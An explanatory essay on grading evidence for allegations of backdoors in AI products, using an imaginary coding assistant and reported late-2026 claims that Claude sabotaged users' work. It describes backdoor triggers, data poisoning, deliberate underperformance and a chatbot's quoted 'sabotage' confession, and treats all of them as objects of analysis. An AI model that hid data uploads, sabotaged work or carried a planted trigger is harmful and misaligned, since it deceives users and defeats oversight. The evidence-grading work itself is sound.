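# Claims of Backdoors in Commercial AI Products: How to Grade the Evidence

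## What a backdoor claim says

In computing, a backdoor is a hidden way to enter or control a system. People now apply the word to chatbots, coding assistants and the models inside them. They typically allege that a product sends private data to its maker, does certain work badly on purpose, or changes its behaviour when it receives a secret signal. Some of these allegations come from security researchers with logs, others from a user with one odd screenshot. Most combine several claims that need different evidence.

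A programmer who uses Quill, an imaginary coding assistant, might post this: "Quill secretly copies your whole project to its maker's servers. They built it to harvest trade secrets, and now they can clone any start-up that uses it." The post contains four claims.

- Behaviour claim: when a user opens a project, Quill sends every file in it to the maker, including files that have nothing to do with the user's request.
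- Concealment claim: the maker hid this from users.
- Purpose claim: someone at the maker installed the upload deliberately, in order to collect trade secrets.
- Consequence claim: the maker can now read the code and use it to copy its customers' products.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Suppose the upload is real. Quill's documentation may describe it on the page about project search, next to a switch that turns it off, in which case it isn't concealed. Or no document may mention it, because an engineer widened the list of files for a test and forgot to narrow it again before release. Users then had no way of knowing about the upload, but nobody intended to harvest anything. Or a manager may have ordered the harvest, but the program cuts each file off after twenty lines, so nobody could rebuild a product from what arrives.

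The consequence claim can also be true when the purpose claim is false. A thief can read files that reached a server by accident as easily as files that someone collected on purpose. If no files leave the machine, though, the other three claims no longer apply, so it makes sense to start with the behaviour claim. A recording of Quill's network traffic is direct evidence of whether the upload happens, but hardly any evidence of why someone wrote the code for it. Each claim therefore needs its own grade of strong, medium or low evidence.

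"Hid" is also ambiguous. The maker may never have mentioned the upload, or it may have disguised the upload as a check for updates. Users are uninformed in either case, but a disguise is also evidence that the upload was deliberate, since people rarely disguise an accident.

### Defining a backdoor

Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors* (2018), complained that researchers and journalists use the term "backdoor" without a rigorous definition. Even the glossary of security terms kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has both a broad definition and a narrow one. The broad one is "an undocumented way of gaining access" to a computer system, which the entry calls a potential security risk. This definition doesn't require intent, so a test account that a developer forgot to delete would qualify. The narrow one covers a malicious program that listens for commands on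 a network port.

NIST defines backdoors differently for AI models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, defines a backdoor poisoning attack as interference with a model's training that makes the model perform a behaviour of the attacker's choosing whenever an input contains a certain pattern. This pattern is the trigger, the input or condition that switches on the hidden behaviour. In the taxonomy's example, a square of white pixels makes an image classifier give the label the attacker wants. Under the related term "trojan", the taxonomy adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use, because otherwise ordinary performance would suffer and users would grow suspicious. In the pixel example, the attacker gains control over an output, not access to a computer, and the definition itself assumes that there is an attacker.

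So two people can both cite NIST and mean different things by "backdoor". Other writers make intent an explicit condition. Thomas (2018), in *Backdoor detection systems for embedded devices*, counts a system as backdoored only if it intentionally includes a way to trigger functions that subvert its expected security. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, proposes that a mechanism must meet all three tests of intent, consent and access.

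A workable definition of a backdoor in an AI product is a deliberately installed, undisclosed function that gives someone access to or control over the product without the user's agreement. "Access" and "undisclosed" come from the glossary, "control" comes from the taxonomy, and the requirements that the function be deliberate and lack the user's agreement come from Zdziarski's tests. A trigger is common but not necessary. Quill's alleged upload, for example, runs every time.

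Under this definition, anyone who calls something a backdoor makes all or part of each of the four claims: a behaviour, its concealment, a purpose, and at least the first half of a consequence, that someone gains access or control. The definition does not require actual harm. *Backdoor*, an entry in a security guide by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), uses the word more loosely for any access that users generally cannot see. Such access can have legitimate uses, according to the entry, such as opening up troubleshooting tools.

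### Things that resemble a backdoor

A backdoor is most similar to a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone in. An intruder who finds a vulnerability may get the same access a backdoor would give. The US Cyberspace Solarium Commission defined a backdoor as "an intentionally designed vulnerability" (reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*). By that definition, the only difference is intent, which is not always clear from the code. Kicksecure's *Backdoor*, a community wiki page, points out that a programmer can introduce the same small error by mistake or by design. This is one reason many people treat the two words as synonyms.

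"Bug" is a broader term still. It covers any mistake that makes a program do something its developers did not want, whether or not the mistake gives anyone unauthorized access. Quill's forgotten test setting would be a bug. Vassilev and colleagues leave bugs out of their taxonomy when the failure involves no adversary.

Telemetry is data about use that a program sends to its maker, such as which features people click and how often the program crashes. Telemetry and backdoors are both intentional, so the way to tell them apart is to check whether the maker disclosed the collection and the user agreed to it. A coding assistant that runs on the provider's servers also has to receive the user's code to work on it. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, points out more generally that anyone who uses a hosted model has to send data to the provider and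 trust the provider not to misuse it. "It sends my code to the company" may thus describe what the maker said the product would do. The allegation becomes serious when more code leaves the machine than the task needs, or when the code goes somewhere the maker never named.

A disclosed restriction is a limit that the maker imposed deliberately and announced, such as a refusal to write malware. It is a form of control that users know about. Quietly lowering the quality of answers for certain customers would come much closer to the definition of a backdoor. I don't expect a clear boundary between the two, and Rescorla doesn't find one either, since some model designers regard material on the Tiananmen Square massacre as undesirable content to filter out, while historians regard the filter as censorship.

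That leaves training residue, which is behaviour left over from training that nobody intended. It is the closest thing a model has to a bug, though there is no faulty line of code to find. Residue can look very similar to a planted trigger. In a February 2026 post on detecting backdoors in open-weight language models, Microsoft wrote that both malicious activity and "benign failures" could produce behaviour that appears normal in most cases and changes under specific conditions. Odd behaviour whenever a certain word appears is therefore evidence for a behaviour claim, but much weaker evidence for a purpose claim.

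### Where hidden behaviour can sit

An AI product has several parts, and different people control them. A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine what it outputs. The maker of a closed product keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers use the model over the internet. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. As of July 2026, Rescorla counts all of the most capable models as closed and names DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi among the good open ones.

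The first place a backdoor could be is the program on the user's machine. In the usual arrangement Rescorla describes, a coding assistant's program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as reading a file or running a command. When the model's output names a tool, the program runs it and returns the result to the model without notifying the user. An upload like Quill's could be ordinary code in this program. Malware could also arrive with the model. Microsoft warns that an attacker can tamper with model files so that merely loading them runs the attacker's code.

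A backdoor on the provider's servers could be in at least three places. The system prompt contains written instructions that the provider usually places ahead of the user's text. Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers and block some of them. Routing is the choice of which model answers a request, and it may send two customers of the same product to different models. Providers can change all three quickly. Rescorla notes that a provider can alter a hosted service at will and create special behaviour for particular users. It can also force false answers on a chosen subject, with little effect on general quality, by detecting the relevant requests and handling them separately. The provider can do all of this without changing the model's weights.

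Hidden behaviour in a model's weights is a learned link between a trigger and a response. A backdoor can also be in the hardware the model runs on. One US government definition, in the *Cyber Glossary*, covers hidden mechanisms in both hardware and software, and Zdziarski applies his tests to both. The chips and the model usually come from different companies, so a claim about hardware may well accuse a company other than the model's developer.

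What an outsider can inspect depends on the part and on the kind of product:

| Place | Closed product | Open-weight model on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Program on the user's machine | The installed program, the files it opens and the traffic it sends; often not the source code | The same, and the source code too if the user picks an open-source program |
| Provider's servers | Inputs and outputs only | Nothing to inspect: the user writes the system prompt and chooses any filters |
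| Weights | Inputs and outputs only, after the servers have had their effect | The numbers, the model's internal activity, and as many tests as the user can afford; usually not the training data |
| Hardware | Practically nothing; the machines stand in the provider's data centre | The user's own machine, though few people can examine a chip |

The right-hand column applies only to someone who runs the model independently. Makers of open-weight models may also offer them through an app or a website, and such a service has its own program, system prompt, filters and servers, like any closed product. The service may censor a subject that the downloaded weights do not, and finding no backdoor in the weights does not rule one out in the service. If an allegation names only "the model", readers cannot tell whether its author tested the weights or the service.

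With a closed product, outsiders mostly depend on black-box tests, which show only a model's inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI systems, argues that auditors should have at least this much access because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. But a hosted service's answers reflect the combined effect of the prompt, filters, routing and weights, so a tester who sees a strange answer usually cannot tell which of them produced it.

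Open weights allow more, though less than the word "open" suggests. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, list what an auditor gains from access to a model's inner workings: stronger attacks, more thorough interpretation, and the ability to train the model further. Some tools work only under these conditions. Microsoft's scanner for triggers needs the model files and cannot examine a model that outsiders reach only through a provider's interface. Reading the weights as one reads a program is another matter. Rescorla considers it impractical for a customer to inspect them and determine whether someone designed the model to behave maliciously, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit weights in the way they can often audit open-source software. (Rescorla adds that open-source software is itself very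 hard to verify, so the contrast is one of degree.)

### Habits that nobody wrote

A model's weights are hard to interpret because of how training produces them. Developers fix the model's structure and set its weights to initial numbers, often random ones. They then run huge amounts of text through it, and a training procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. In Rescorla's example, the most likely next word after "four score and seven" is "years". Developers then train the model further on a much smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour, such as conversations, or have people or other AI systems evaluate its outputs and adjust the weights to favour the preferred ones. Nobody writes a rule for a particular answer. The developers choose the data and the scoring, and the model can pick up habits from regularities in either,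 including ones the developers never noticed.

A harmless example shows how a model can pick up a behaviour its developer didn't intend. Beginning with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit partly to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the company had unknowingly given such metaphors particularly high rewards. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026) cites internal figures that put the rise at 175 per cent for "goblin" and 52 per cent for "gremlin". Tech Edition also quotes Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, on something OpenAI added deliberately, a line about the creatures in the system prompt of Codex, its coding tool.

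A more worrying allegation is that Quill produces insecure password code whenever the comments in a project are in Portuguese. This claim about behaviour could be equally true whether the cause is in Quill's program or in its weights. If the program contains a passage that checks the language and then swaps in weaker code, a person wrote that passage. The company's records probably show who wrote it and when, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for it. If the cause is in the weights, an innocent reason is easy to find, since much of the Portuguese-language code in the training data may have come from old tutorials with bad security. A saboteur could also have produced the same behaviour by planting examples in that data.

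*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows formally that, without some knowledge of how the training data is structured, planted backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur in the data naturally. Detection becomes possible with added assumptions. The paper assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data and uses this to build a detection method with theoretical guarantees. This result concerns people who have the training data, and an outsider with only the weights has less information than they do.

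Even proof that someone planted a trigger would not show that the maker did it. Developers collect training text from the open internet, where outsiders can plant malicious examples, and Rescorla cites an experiment in which 250 of these were enough for a successful attack. A purpose claim about weights therefore has to show that someone intended the behaviour and who that was. Most of the evidence for this is outside the model, in the training data, the training code and documentation, and the findings of internal evaluations. Casper and colleagues call access to such material "outside-the-box" and report that, as of 2024, audits of the leading systems had relied mainly on queries and outputs.

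## How to grade evidence as strong, medium or low

Someone who judges a backdoor claim from outside may have only a screenshot, a recording of network traffic or a statement from a former employee. Some of these are much stronger evidence than others. Two readers may both call a screenshot "evidence" but mean different things, and a common scale at least lets them see where they disagree.

The scale below, which grades evidence as strong, medium or low, combines ideas from GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence; the Admiralty code, which military analysts use to rate reports; and Directive 203, the US intelligence agencies' rules for writing about uncertainty. No official body has issued this scale.

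### GRADE

GRADE stands for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. Its developers began work in 2000, partly to end the confusion that many competing grading systems had caused in health care. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use it.

Reviewers who use GRADE rate the evidence for each outcome separately, as high, moderate, low or very low, so the same studies may give high certainty that a drug lowers blood pressure but low certainty that it prevents deaths. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts evidence from randomised trials at high and evidence from non-randomised studies at low, because patients who received a treatment outside a trial may differ from those who didn't in ways that statistical adjustment can't remove.

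Five problems can lower the rating:

- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how the researchers ran the studies
- imprecision, usually because there is too little data
- inconsistency between the studies' results
- indirectness, when the studies examined different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question
- publication bias, when unwelcome results stay in a drawer.

The grade can rise if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if the finding appears even though any remaining bias would have worked against it.

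A case series is a study that includes only people who received the treatment, with no comparison group. Guyatt and colleagues almost always rate such studies very low. A collection of complaints from Quill's users has the same defect, because it doesn't show how often the same thing happens to people who use something else. Guyatt and colleagues make an exception for a study of more than 97,000 outpatient colonoscopies, which found bleeding in 1.64 and perforation in 0.85 of every 1,000 patients within 30 days. They consider these figures as reliable as those from a rigorous trial, even without a comparison group, because people who haven't had a colonoscopy hardly ever suffer a perforated bowel in any given month.

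A canary file, which contains a unique marker, can do the same for an upload claim. A tester plants the file to see whether anyone copies or sends it. If the marker turns up on the maker's server, the tester hardly needs a control group, since a long random string does not get there by chance.

### The Admiralty code

The Admiralty code has been widely used in defence and security since the 1940s. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures*, an undated draft, contains a version in which the analyst gives every piece of information a letter and a number. The letter is for the source's reliability, from A for completely reliable to E for unreliable. The number is for the credibility of the information itself, from 1 for completely credible to 5 for improbable. F and 6 mean that the analyst cannot judge. A probably true report from a usually reliable source gets B2.

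NATO wants analysts to choose the letter and the number independently, so that a source's good name does not make a doubtful report look better. This matters for backdoor claims, where the reliability of the source often doesn't match the credibility of the information. An anonymous account may post a script that anyone can run to see Quill's upload. The source is an F, but the information could be a 2 once a few readers have run the script. A respected security firm that announces a backdoor but withholds every technical detail might get a B3.

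People find it hard to judge the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of its information. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) showed 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts information with Admiralty ratings and asked how accurate, informative, trustworthy and useful it was. Trust depended more on the source's rating than on the information's. Participants' repeated judgements were less consistent when one rating was high and the other low, or when both were high or both low, than when the two were moderately close. The anonymous account with the working script pairs a low source rating with a high information rating, so readers will probably give the script less credit than it deserves.

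### Directive 203

The US rules came out of the failed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which, according to the US National Intelligence University (NIU), used confidence language without explaining it. After that estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress required reviewers to check whether analysts express uncertainty properly, and a 2007 directive turned the requirement into rules. In 2015, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) replaced that directive with *Analytic Standards*, which has since been amended.

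Directive 203 separates probability, which is how likely something is, from confidence, which is how good the basis for that judgement is. That basis includes the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic. For example, someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both say the chance of heads is 50 per cent, the first with high confidence and the second with low confidence.

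ODNI prescribes seven probability bands, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 per cent) through "roughly even chance" (45 to 55 per cent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 per cent). Analysts must not state a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. The words for probability also need definitions, because "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent to ODNI and 60 to 90 per cent to NATO.

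The grades strong, medium and low are closer to confidence than to probability. "Low evidence" means that the basis for a claim is poor, not that the claim is probably false. A careful statement about Quill could therefore read: "It is unlikely that Quill uploads whole projects. The evidence on this is low, because nobody has examined the current version."

ODNI also requires analysts to consider other explanations, separate information from assumptions, describe a source's access, motives and possible bias, and name developments that would change their judgement. Most of these requirements apply to backdoor claims with little change.

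### The three grades

| Criterion | Strong | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact available | Others can get the original file, traffic recording or trace (the full record of a model's inputs, outputs and actions in one run) | The accuser has published part of it or shown it to an outside expert | A screenshot, a retelling or nothing |
| Conditions stated | Version, date, settings and inputs, in enough detail to repeat the test | Most of these, with gaps that the accuser could fill | Few or none |
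| Comparison run | The same test without the suspected cause, over enough runs to rule out chance; or an effect that could hardly arise any other way | A comparison with few runs, or one in which several things changed at once | None |
| Independent replication | People with their own copy and no stake in the outcome got the same result | Nobody has tried yet, but others could | Competent attempts failed, or nobody could try |
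| Rival explanations excluded | The accuser tested the plausible innocent explanations and they failed | The accuser named them, but at least one remains open | The accuser did not consider them |
| Interests declared | Declared, or people without a stake got the same result | Partly declared, but anyone can check the main result | Undeclared, and the result depends on the accuser's word |

The lowest mark in any of the six rows sets the grade. Evidence is strong only if it reaches the "strong" column in every row, and a single "low" mark makes it low. The rule is strict because success on one criterion rarely makes up for failure on another. Suppose a tester records a thousand runs in which Quill writes insecure password code for a project with Portuguese comments, and never tries the same project with English comments. The recordings show that Quill writes insecure password code, but not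 whether the Portuguese comments have anything to do with it.

Someone could reasonably draw the line elsewhere. Medical reviewers face the same problem when they decide how many flaws make a study unreliable. Guyatt and colleagues describe three reviews with different thresholds: one flaw, two out of seven, and three out of eight. They see no definitive way to choose the number, and recommend that reviewers state their threshold and the reason for it. The same advice applies to backdoor claims. The GRADE Working Group also discourages "modified GRADE approaches", so nobody should present a grade from this table as a GRADE rating.

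The quickest way to raise a grade is usually to publish the artefact and the test conditions, so that others can make the comparison and replicate the result. Evidence is also stronger if the effect grows with its suspected cause. For example, if the amount of data leaving the machine increases with the size of the project, a routine check for updates is no longer a plausible explanation. A result that appears under unfavourable conditions also raises the grade, such as an upload that continues when the program could easily have detected the test.

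Several things lower a grade:

- Other people repeat the test under the same conditions and find nothing. A failure on a later version counts for much less, since a provider can change a hosted service overnight.
- The test concerned something other than the product in dispute. Someone who accuses a chatbot app but tested only the downloadable weights has indirect evidence at best.
- The accuser ran the test only a few times. Most chatbots vary their answers, so three strange ones may be chance.
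- The accuser published a selection. If a harmless model gives a certain odd answer once in a thousand tries and 10,000 people try it, about ten of them will get a striking screenshot. The other 9,990 have nothing to post.

A reviewer should also write down what would change the grade, as ODNI requires of its analysts. "Medium until someone outside the company repeats the test on version 4.2" is more useful than "medium". Reviewers should not treat low as a safe default. ODNI warns analysts against avoiding difficult judgements to lower their risk of being wrong, and marking every allegation low is a way of avoiding them.

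### A grade for each claim

GRADE's practice of rating each outcome separately suits the four claims about behaviour, concealment, purpose and consequence.

The evidence for the behaviour claim would be strong in the following case. A researcher opens a test project of 200 files, including a canary file, in Quill and records the network traffic. All 200 files leave the machine. When she opens the same project in a plain text editor, nothing leaves. She publishes the recording, the version number and every step, and a university team gets the same result with its own copy.

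The artefacts for the concealment claim are the manual, the privacy policy and the settings pages as they stood on the day of the test. The researcher has saved copies of them all, and none mentions the upload. But the evidence is medium because she hasn't seen the contract that business customers sign, which may describe it.

Her only evidence for the claim about purpose is the upload, which a forgotten test setting would explain just as well. The evidence is therefore graded low, and raising the grade would require internal messages or the history of the source code.

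The claim about consequences has two parts. The evidence that the maker can read the files is as strong as the evidence for the upload, because the files arrive complete. Nobody has shown that the maker could use them to clone any start-up, so the evidence for that part is low.

Two teams have shown that Quill uploads whole projects, which its public documentation does not mention. Nobody outside the company knows why this happens. The original post about Quill was right about the uploads but had no support for its most serious accusation.

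The grade of the behaviour claim also limits the grades of the others. For example, the evidence that a company hid an upload can't be strong if the evidence for the upload itself is low. A leaked memo ordering the upload fits this rule because, if genuine, it is evidence for both the behaviour and the purpose and raises both grades.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

The table says nothing about how far a piece of evidence should change anyone's mind. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, does. Let H be the claim and E the evidence. The probability of the claim, given the evidence, is

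P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

The probability that the claim is false, given the same evidence, is

P(not H given E) = P(E given not H) × P(not H) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), which is awkward to estimate. What remains is the odds form:

P(H given E) / P(not H given E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E given H) / P(E given not H)]

The new odds that a claim is true are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however dramatic it looks. Odds of a to b correspond to a probability of a / (a + b).

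Take the claim that Quill uploads whole projects. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose one such allegation in 1,000 is true, so the odds before any evidence are 1 to 999.

A user now asks Quill's chatbot whether it secretly uploads files, and the chatbot answers yes. Suppose the chance of this answer is 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, since chatbots often agree with a leading question. The answer is then 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true, which raises the claim's probability from 0.1 to 0.15 per cent.

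Without the confession, the chance that the claim is true starts again at 1 in 1,000. An analyst takes Quill's program apart, finds code that uploads every file, and gets the same result when she repeats the work from the beginning. Suppose the chance of this finding is 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.001 if it is false, because she may have misread the code or examined a tampered copy. The likelihood ratio is then 900. An independent team then repeats the analysis, and its result has a likelihood ratio of 50.

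| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| Chatbot's confession | 1.5 | 1.5 to 999 | 0.15% |
| Reproduced software analysis, starting again from 0.1% | 900 | 900 to 999 | 47% |
| Independent replication, added to the analysis | 50 | 45,000 to 999 | 98% |

Many people find the 47 per cent surprisingly low for such good evidence, but it is low because false allegations far outnumber true ones. Of a million allegations, 1,000 are true and 999,000 are false. The analysis would confirm 900 of the true ones and wrongly confirm 999 of the false ones, so 900 of its 1,899 confirmations, or 47 per cent, would be correct. The chatbot would confess in 900 of the true cases and 599,400 of the false ones.

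The replication has a ratio of 50 rather than another 900 because the two analyses are not completely independent. If the first analyst was wrong, whatever misled her could also mislead the second team. For example, both may have downloaded the same tampered installer. A team that gets its copy from a different place and uses different tools removes some of these shared causes of error, so its result deserves a higher ratio.

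The result also depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If the analysis would produce a false finding once in 100 cases, not once in 1,000, its ratio drops to 90 and the probability after it is only 8 per cent. If we start by assuming that one allegation in 100 is true, the original analysis raises the probability to 90 per cent. It would be a mistake to report "47 per cent" for a real product as if someone had measured it. The calculation is useful for comparing pieces of evidence, and no reasonable change in the numbers alters the comparison here. Even with a starting point of one in 100, the confession raises the probability to no more than 1.5 per cent.

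Bayes' rule also explains why the criteria in the grading table matter. Most of them raise the likelihood ratio by lowering its denominator, the probability that the same evidence would appear if the claim were false. A comparison makes coincidence less likely, a published artefact makes forgery easier to catch, and a replication guards against one person's mistakes. Investigators often focus on the numerator instead, by showing that the evidence fits the claim. The chatbot's confession fits the claim too, but it could also appear if the claim were false.

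The 98 per cent applies only to the behaviour claim, that the upload is real. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the maker hid the upload if it is real, and a 50 per cent chance that someone installed it on purpose if the maker hid it. The probability of a deliberate, hidden upload is then 0.98 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 39 per cent.

### Why ten reposts count once

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each new item adds information that the earlier ones did not contain. Suppose the user posts a screenshot of the chatbot's confession and ten other accounts repost it. People repost a screenshot because it is alarming or funny, so once it exists, the reposts are about as probable whether or not the claim is true. Each repost therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the probability stays at about 0.15 per cent.

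A reader who counts the original and the ten reposts as eleven separate confessions multiplies by 1.5 eleven times, which gives a ratio of about 86 and a probability of 8 per cent, more than fifty times too high. The error grows quickly as the evidence gets stronger. A screenshot with a ratio of 3 should give a probability of 0.3 per cent, but counting it eleven times gives over 99 per cent.

Professionals make this mistake too. NATO warns of "circular reporting", in which many intermediaries pass on a report from a single source until it seems to have many sources. The remedy is to trace every report to its original source. Three newspaper articles that cite the same researcher are one source. If eleven users each asked the chatbot on their own, their reports would be better evidence than eleven reposts. They still wouldn't be eleven independent sources, because the same model's tendency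 to agree with users would affect every answer.

A repost counts as new evidence, and gets its own rating, when the poster adds original material, such as a recording of traffic from their own machine.

### What each grade justifies

Grading the evidence is a separate task from deciding what to do about it. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) calls this separation the defining feature of GRADE. A doctor may have excellent evidence that a treatment adds a few months of life and still recommend it only weakly, because many patients will not think the extra months are worth the side effects. A strong recommendation can also rest on weak evidence, but this should be rare. According to *Core GRADE 7*, strong recommendations generally need high or moderate certainty evidence, and low certainty evidence leads to conditional recommendations except in special circumstances.

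How much evidence an action needs depends on the loss it would prevent if the claim is true and the harm it would do if the claim is false. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, L the loss prevented and C the harm done. The action is worth taking when p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L). If a company would lose 99 times as much from leaked code as from a week without Quill, it should stop using Quill for that week if p is above 1 per cent. If a false public accusation does nine times as much damage as silence about a true one, the accuser should wait until p is above 90 per cent.

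In the worked example, the chatbot's confession left the probability at 0.15 per cent. That is too low to justify even the week's pause, but emailing the maker takes so little effort that it may still be worth doing.

| Action | Reasonable minimum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Private report to the vendor | Low evidence for the behaviour | It costs little, and the vendor can check what outsiders can't |
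| Temporary restriction, such as keeping Quill away from confidential projects | Medium evidence for the behaviour; low if the possible harm is grave and the restriction is cheap | The user can lift it again, and should set a date for deciding whether to |
| Public accusation | Strong evidence for every claim in the accusation | A correction rarely reaches everyone who read the accusation |
| Legal ban | Strong evidence for the behaviour and the consequence, after the maker has had a chance to answer; strong evidence for purpose too if the law punishes intent | It binds everyone, including people who accept the risk, and is slow to undo |

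A security manager can temporarily restrict a product without knowing why it uploads files. A public accusation, however, requires strong evidence for everything it claims. "Quill uploads whole projects" requires strong evidence of that behaviour, while "Quill spies on its customers" also requires strong evidence of concealment and purpose. A researcher with medium evidence can still publish it if she includes the grade and the open questions. Others can then repeat the test, and she accuses nobody of more than she can support.

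A government may also ban a product because of who owns its maker or which state could force the maker to hand over data. Such a ban needs evidence about ownership and law, but no one has to believe that the product contains a backdoor.

### Does waiting for proof favour whoever hides things?

A critic could object that this approach rewards concealment, because only careless companies leave evidence. The maker of a closed product decides who may inspect it and can change it after the first complaint. If nobody may make an accusation without strong evidence, the most skilful culprits will never be accused, and their customers will be harmed.

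Suppose a search finds only one in twenty well-hidden backdoors and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.95, and an estimated probability of a backdoor of 0.1 per cent falls to 0.095 per cent. A company that advertises such a result as proof that its product has no backdoor greatly overstates the evidence.

But the same calculation means that a lack of evidence is not a sign that the maker has hidden a backdoor well. If finding something would raise the probability of a backdoor, finding nothing must lower it, at least slightly, because the probability before the search is the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. A refusal to allow inspection counts against the maker only to the extent that guilty makers refuse more often than innocent ones, who also have trade secrets to protect.

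The thresholds above also allow some action on low evidence, while the objection applies to a rule that requires proof before anyone acts. A user with low evidence can write to the vendor and, when the stakes are high, keep confidential files out of the product. A large customer can also make inspection a condition of buying. This puts the burden on the vendor, which holds the evidence, without accusing anyone.

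Lower standards for public accusations would also make deception easier. NATO reminds analysts that opponents manipulate and falsify evidence to mislead them. A competitor or a hostile government can forge a screenshot in minutes. If a screenshot were enough for an accusation, the advantage would shift from people who hide backdoors to people who fabricate evidence of them.

The drawback is that some real backdoors will not be publicly alleged for years, or ever. A buyer for whom a single leak would be a disaster may reasonably refuse any product that outsiders cannot inspect, even if nobody has alleged anything against it.

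## User complaints, screenshots and chatbot confessions

Most allegations about AI products begin with users' complaints. In late November 2026, complaints about Claude, a family of AI models from the US company Anthropic, grew within days into claims that the models secretly sabotage users' work. Pietro Schirano, a start-up founder, wrote on X on 24 November that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" when people use them for research. The post drew nearly 3 million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026). Other users then posted pictures, code audits and logs.

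An accusation of "sabotage" makes one claim about Claude's behaviour and another about the purpose behind it. The behaviour claim can be narrow or broad. The narrow version is that Claude did something in one project that the user hadn't asked for or had forbidden. The broad version is that Claude does this systematically, especially in AI research, where its users might compete with Anthropic. Nearly everything users posted that week concerned a single project, so at best it supports the narrow version.

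### What Claude wrote when users confronted it

According to the Vietnamese news site Soha, Schirano said that when he confronted Claude, it called its behaviour a mistake and explained nothing further. Soha adds that he has a contract with Anthropic, which if anything gave him a reason to keep quiet. But a retelling of a chat is low-grade evidence under the grading table, and a model that had simply made a mistake would probably give the same answer.

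The website Freedom Bunker reports that another user pressed Claude about a matchmaking company's complaint and got a more dramatic answer: "That was sabotage of that user, full stop." Claude added that it could not "confirm or rule out a motive". This chat presumably had nothing to do with the company's project, in which case Claude was commenting on a news story, as any reader might.

A model's account of itself is weak evidence. Training changes the weights but leaves no record that the model could consult to find out why it has a certain habit. What it writes about its own training comes from whatever text it has seen on the subject, which may include news stories about sabotage. A new chat also usually doesn't contain the old session. If the user pastes in the log, the model can comment on it, but the evidence is then the log, which a person can also read.

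Chatbots tend to agree with leading questions partly because they are trained on human ratings, and people often prefer agreeable answers. A question such as "Why did you sabotage my code?" already contains the accusation, so the easiest way to continue the conversation is to supply a reason. Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, made a similar argument in a blog post about the Claude allegations. According to El Observador's *Anthropic niega que Claude “sabotee” trabajos*, he wrote that asking a model proves nothing, because it will generally apologise when a user confronts it after a disappointing session, even if its choice was good.

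Anyone can test how weak a confession is as evidence by accusing Claude of sabotage in 20 sessions where its work was fine and counting the confessions. If it confesses in 12 of them, the likelihood ratio of a confession is at most 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, only slightly more than the 1.5 assumed for Quill's chatbot.

A chatbot's denial is no better as evidence than a confession, because someone who trained a model to sabotage work could also train it to deny doing so, and a model without that training may deny it too. A confession becomes useful only when it contains a detail that the user didn't know and can check, such as the name of a file and the line that slows the program down. If the user opens the file and finds that line, the line itself is the evidence and the confession is no longer needed.

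### Two image models

On 27 November a developer who posts as Astropulse and makes the Retro Diffusion image models published two grids of pixel art. A model that Claude had helped him build was still producing broken sprites (small video game figures) after 24,000 training steps, each a small adjustment of the model's weights. A model he had built with Gemini 4 Neon, a new Google model, was producing clean sprites after 4,000. He said that Claude had built something different from what it had described, ignored explicit instructions, slowed the training and given the model too few high-resolution examples. His earlier, smaller model had none of these problems.

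The grids make it plausible that the first project went badly, but they are poor evidence that Claude spoiled it. Anthropic's Edwin Arbus replied that the test wasn't side by side, because the Neon session "was started on top of Claude". If that is right, Neon began with Claude's code and could learn from its visible failure, an advantage any second attempt has. Repeating the work in the opposite order would test this. There was also only one run of each project, and the step counts are hard to compare because one step may process eight pictures in one program and 800 in another.

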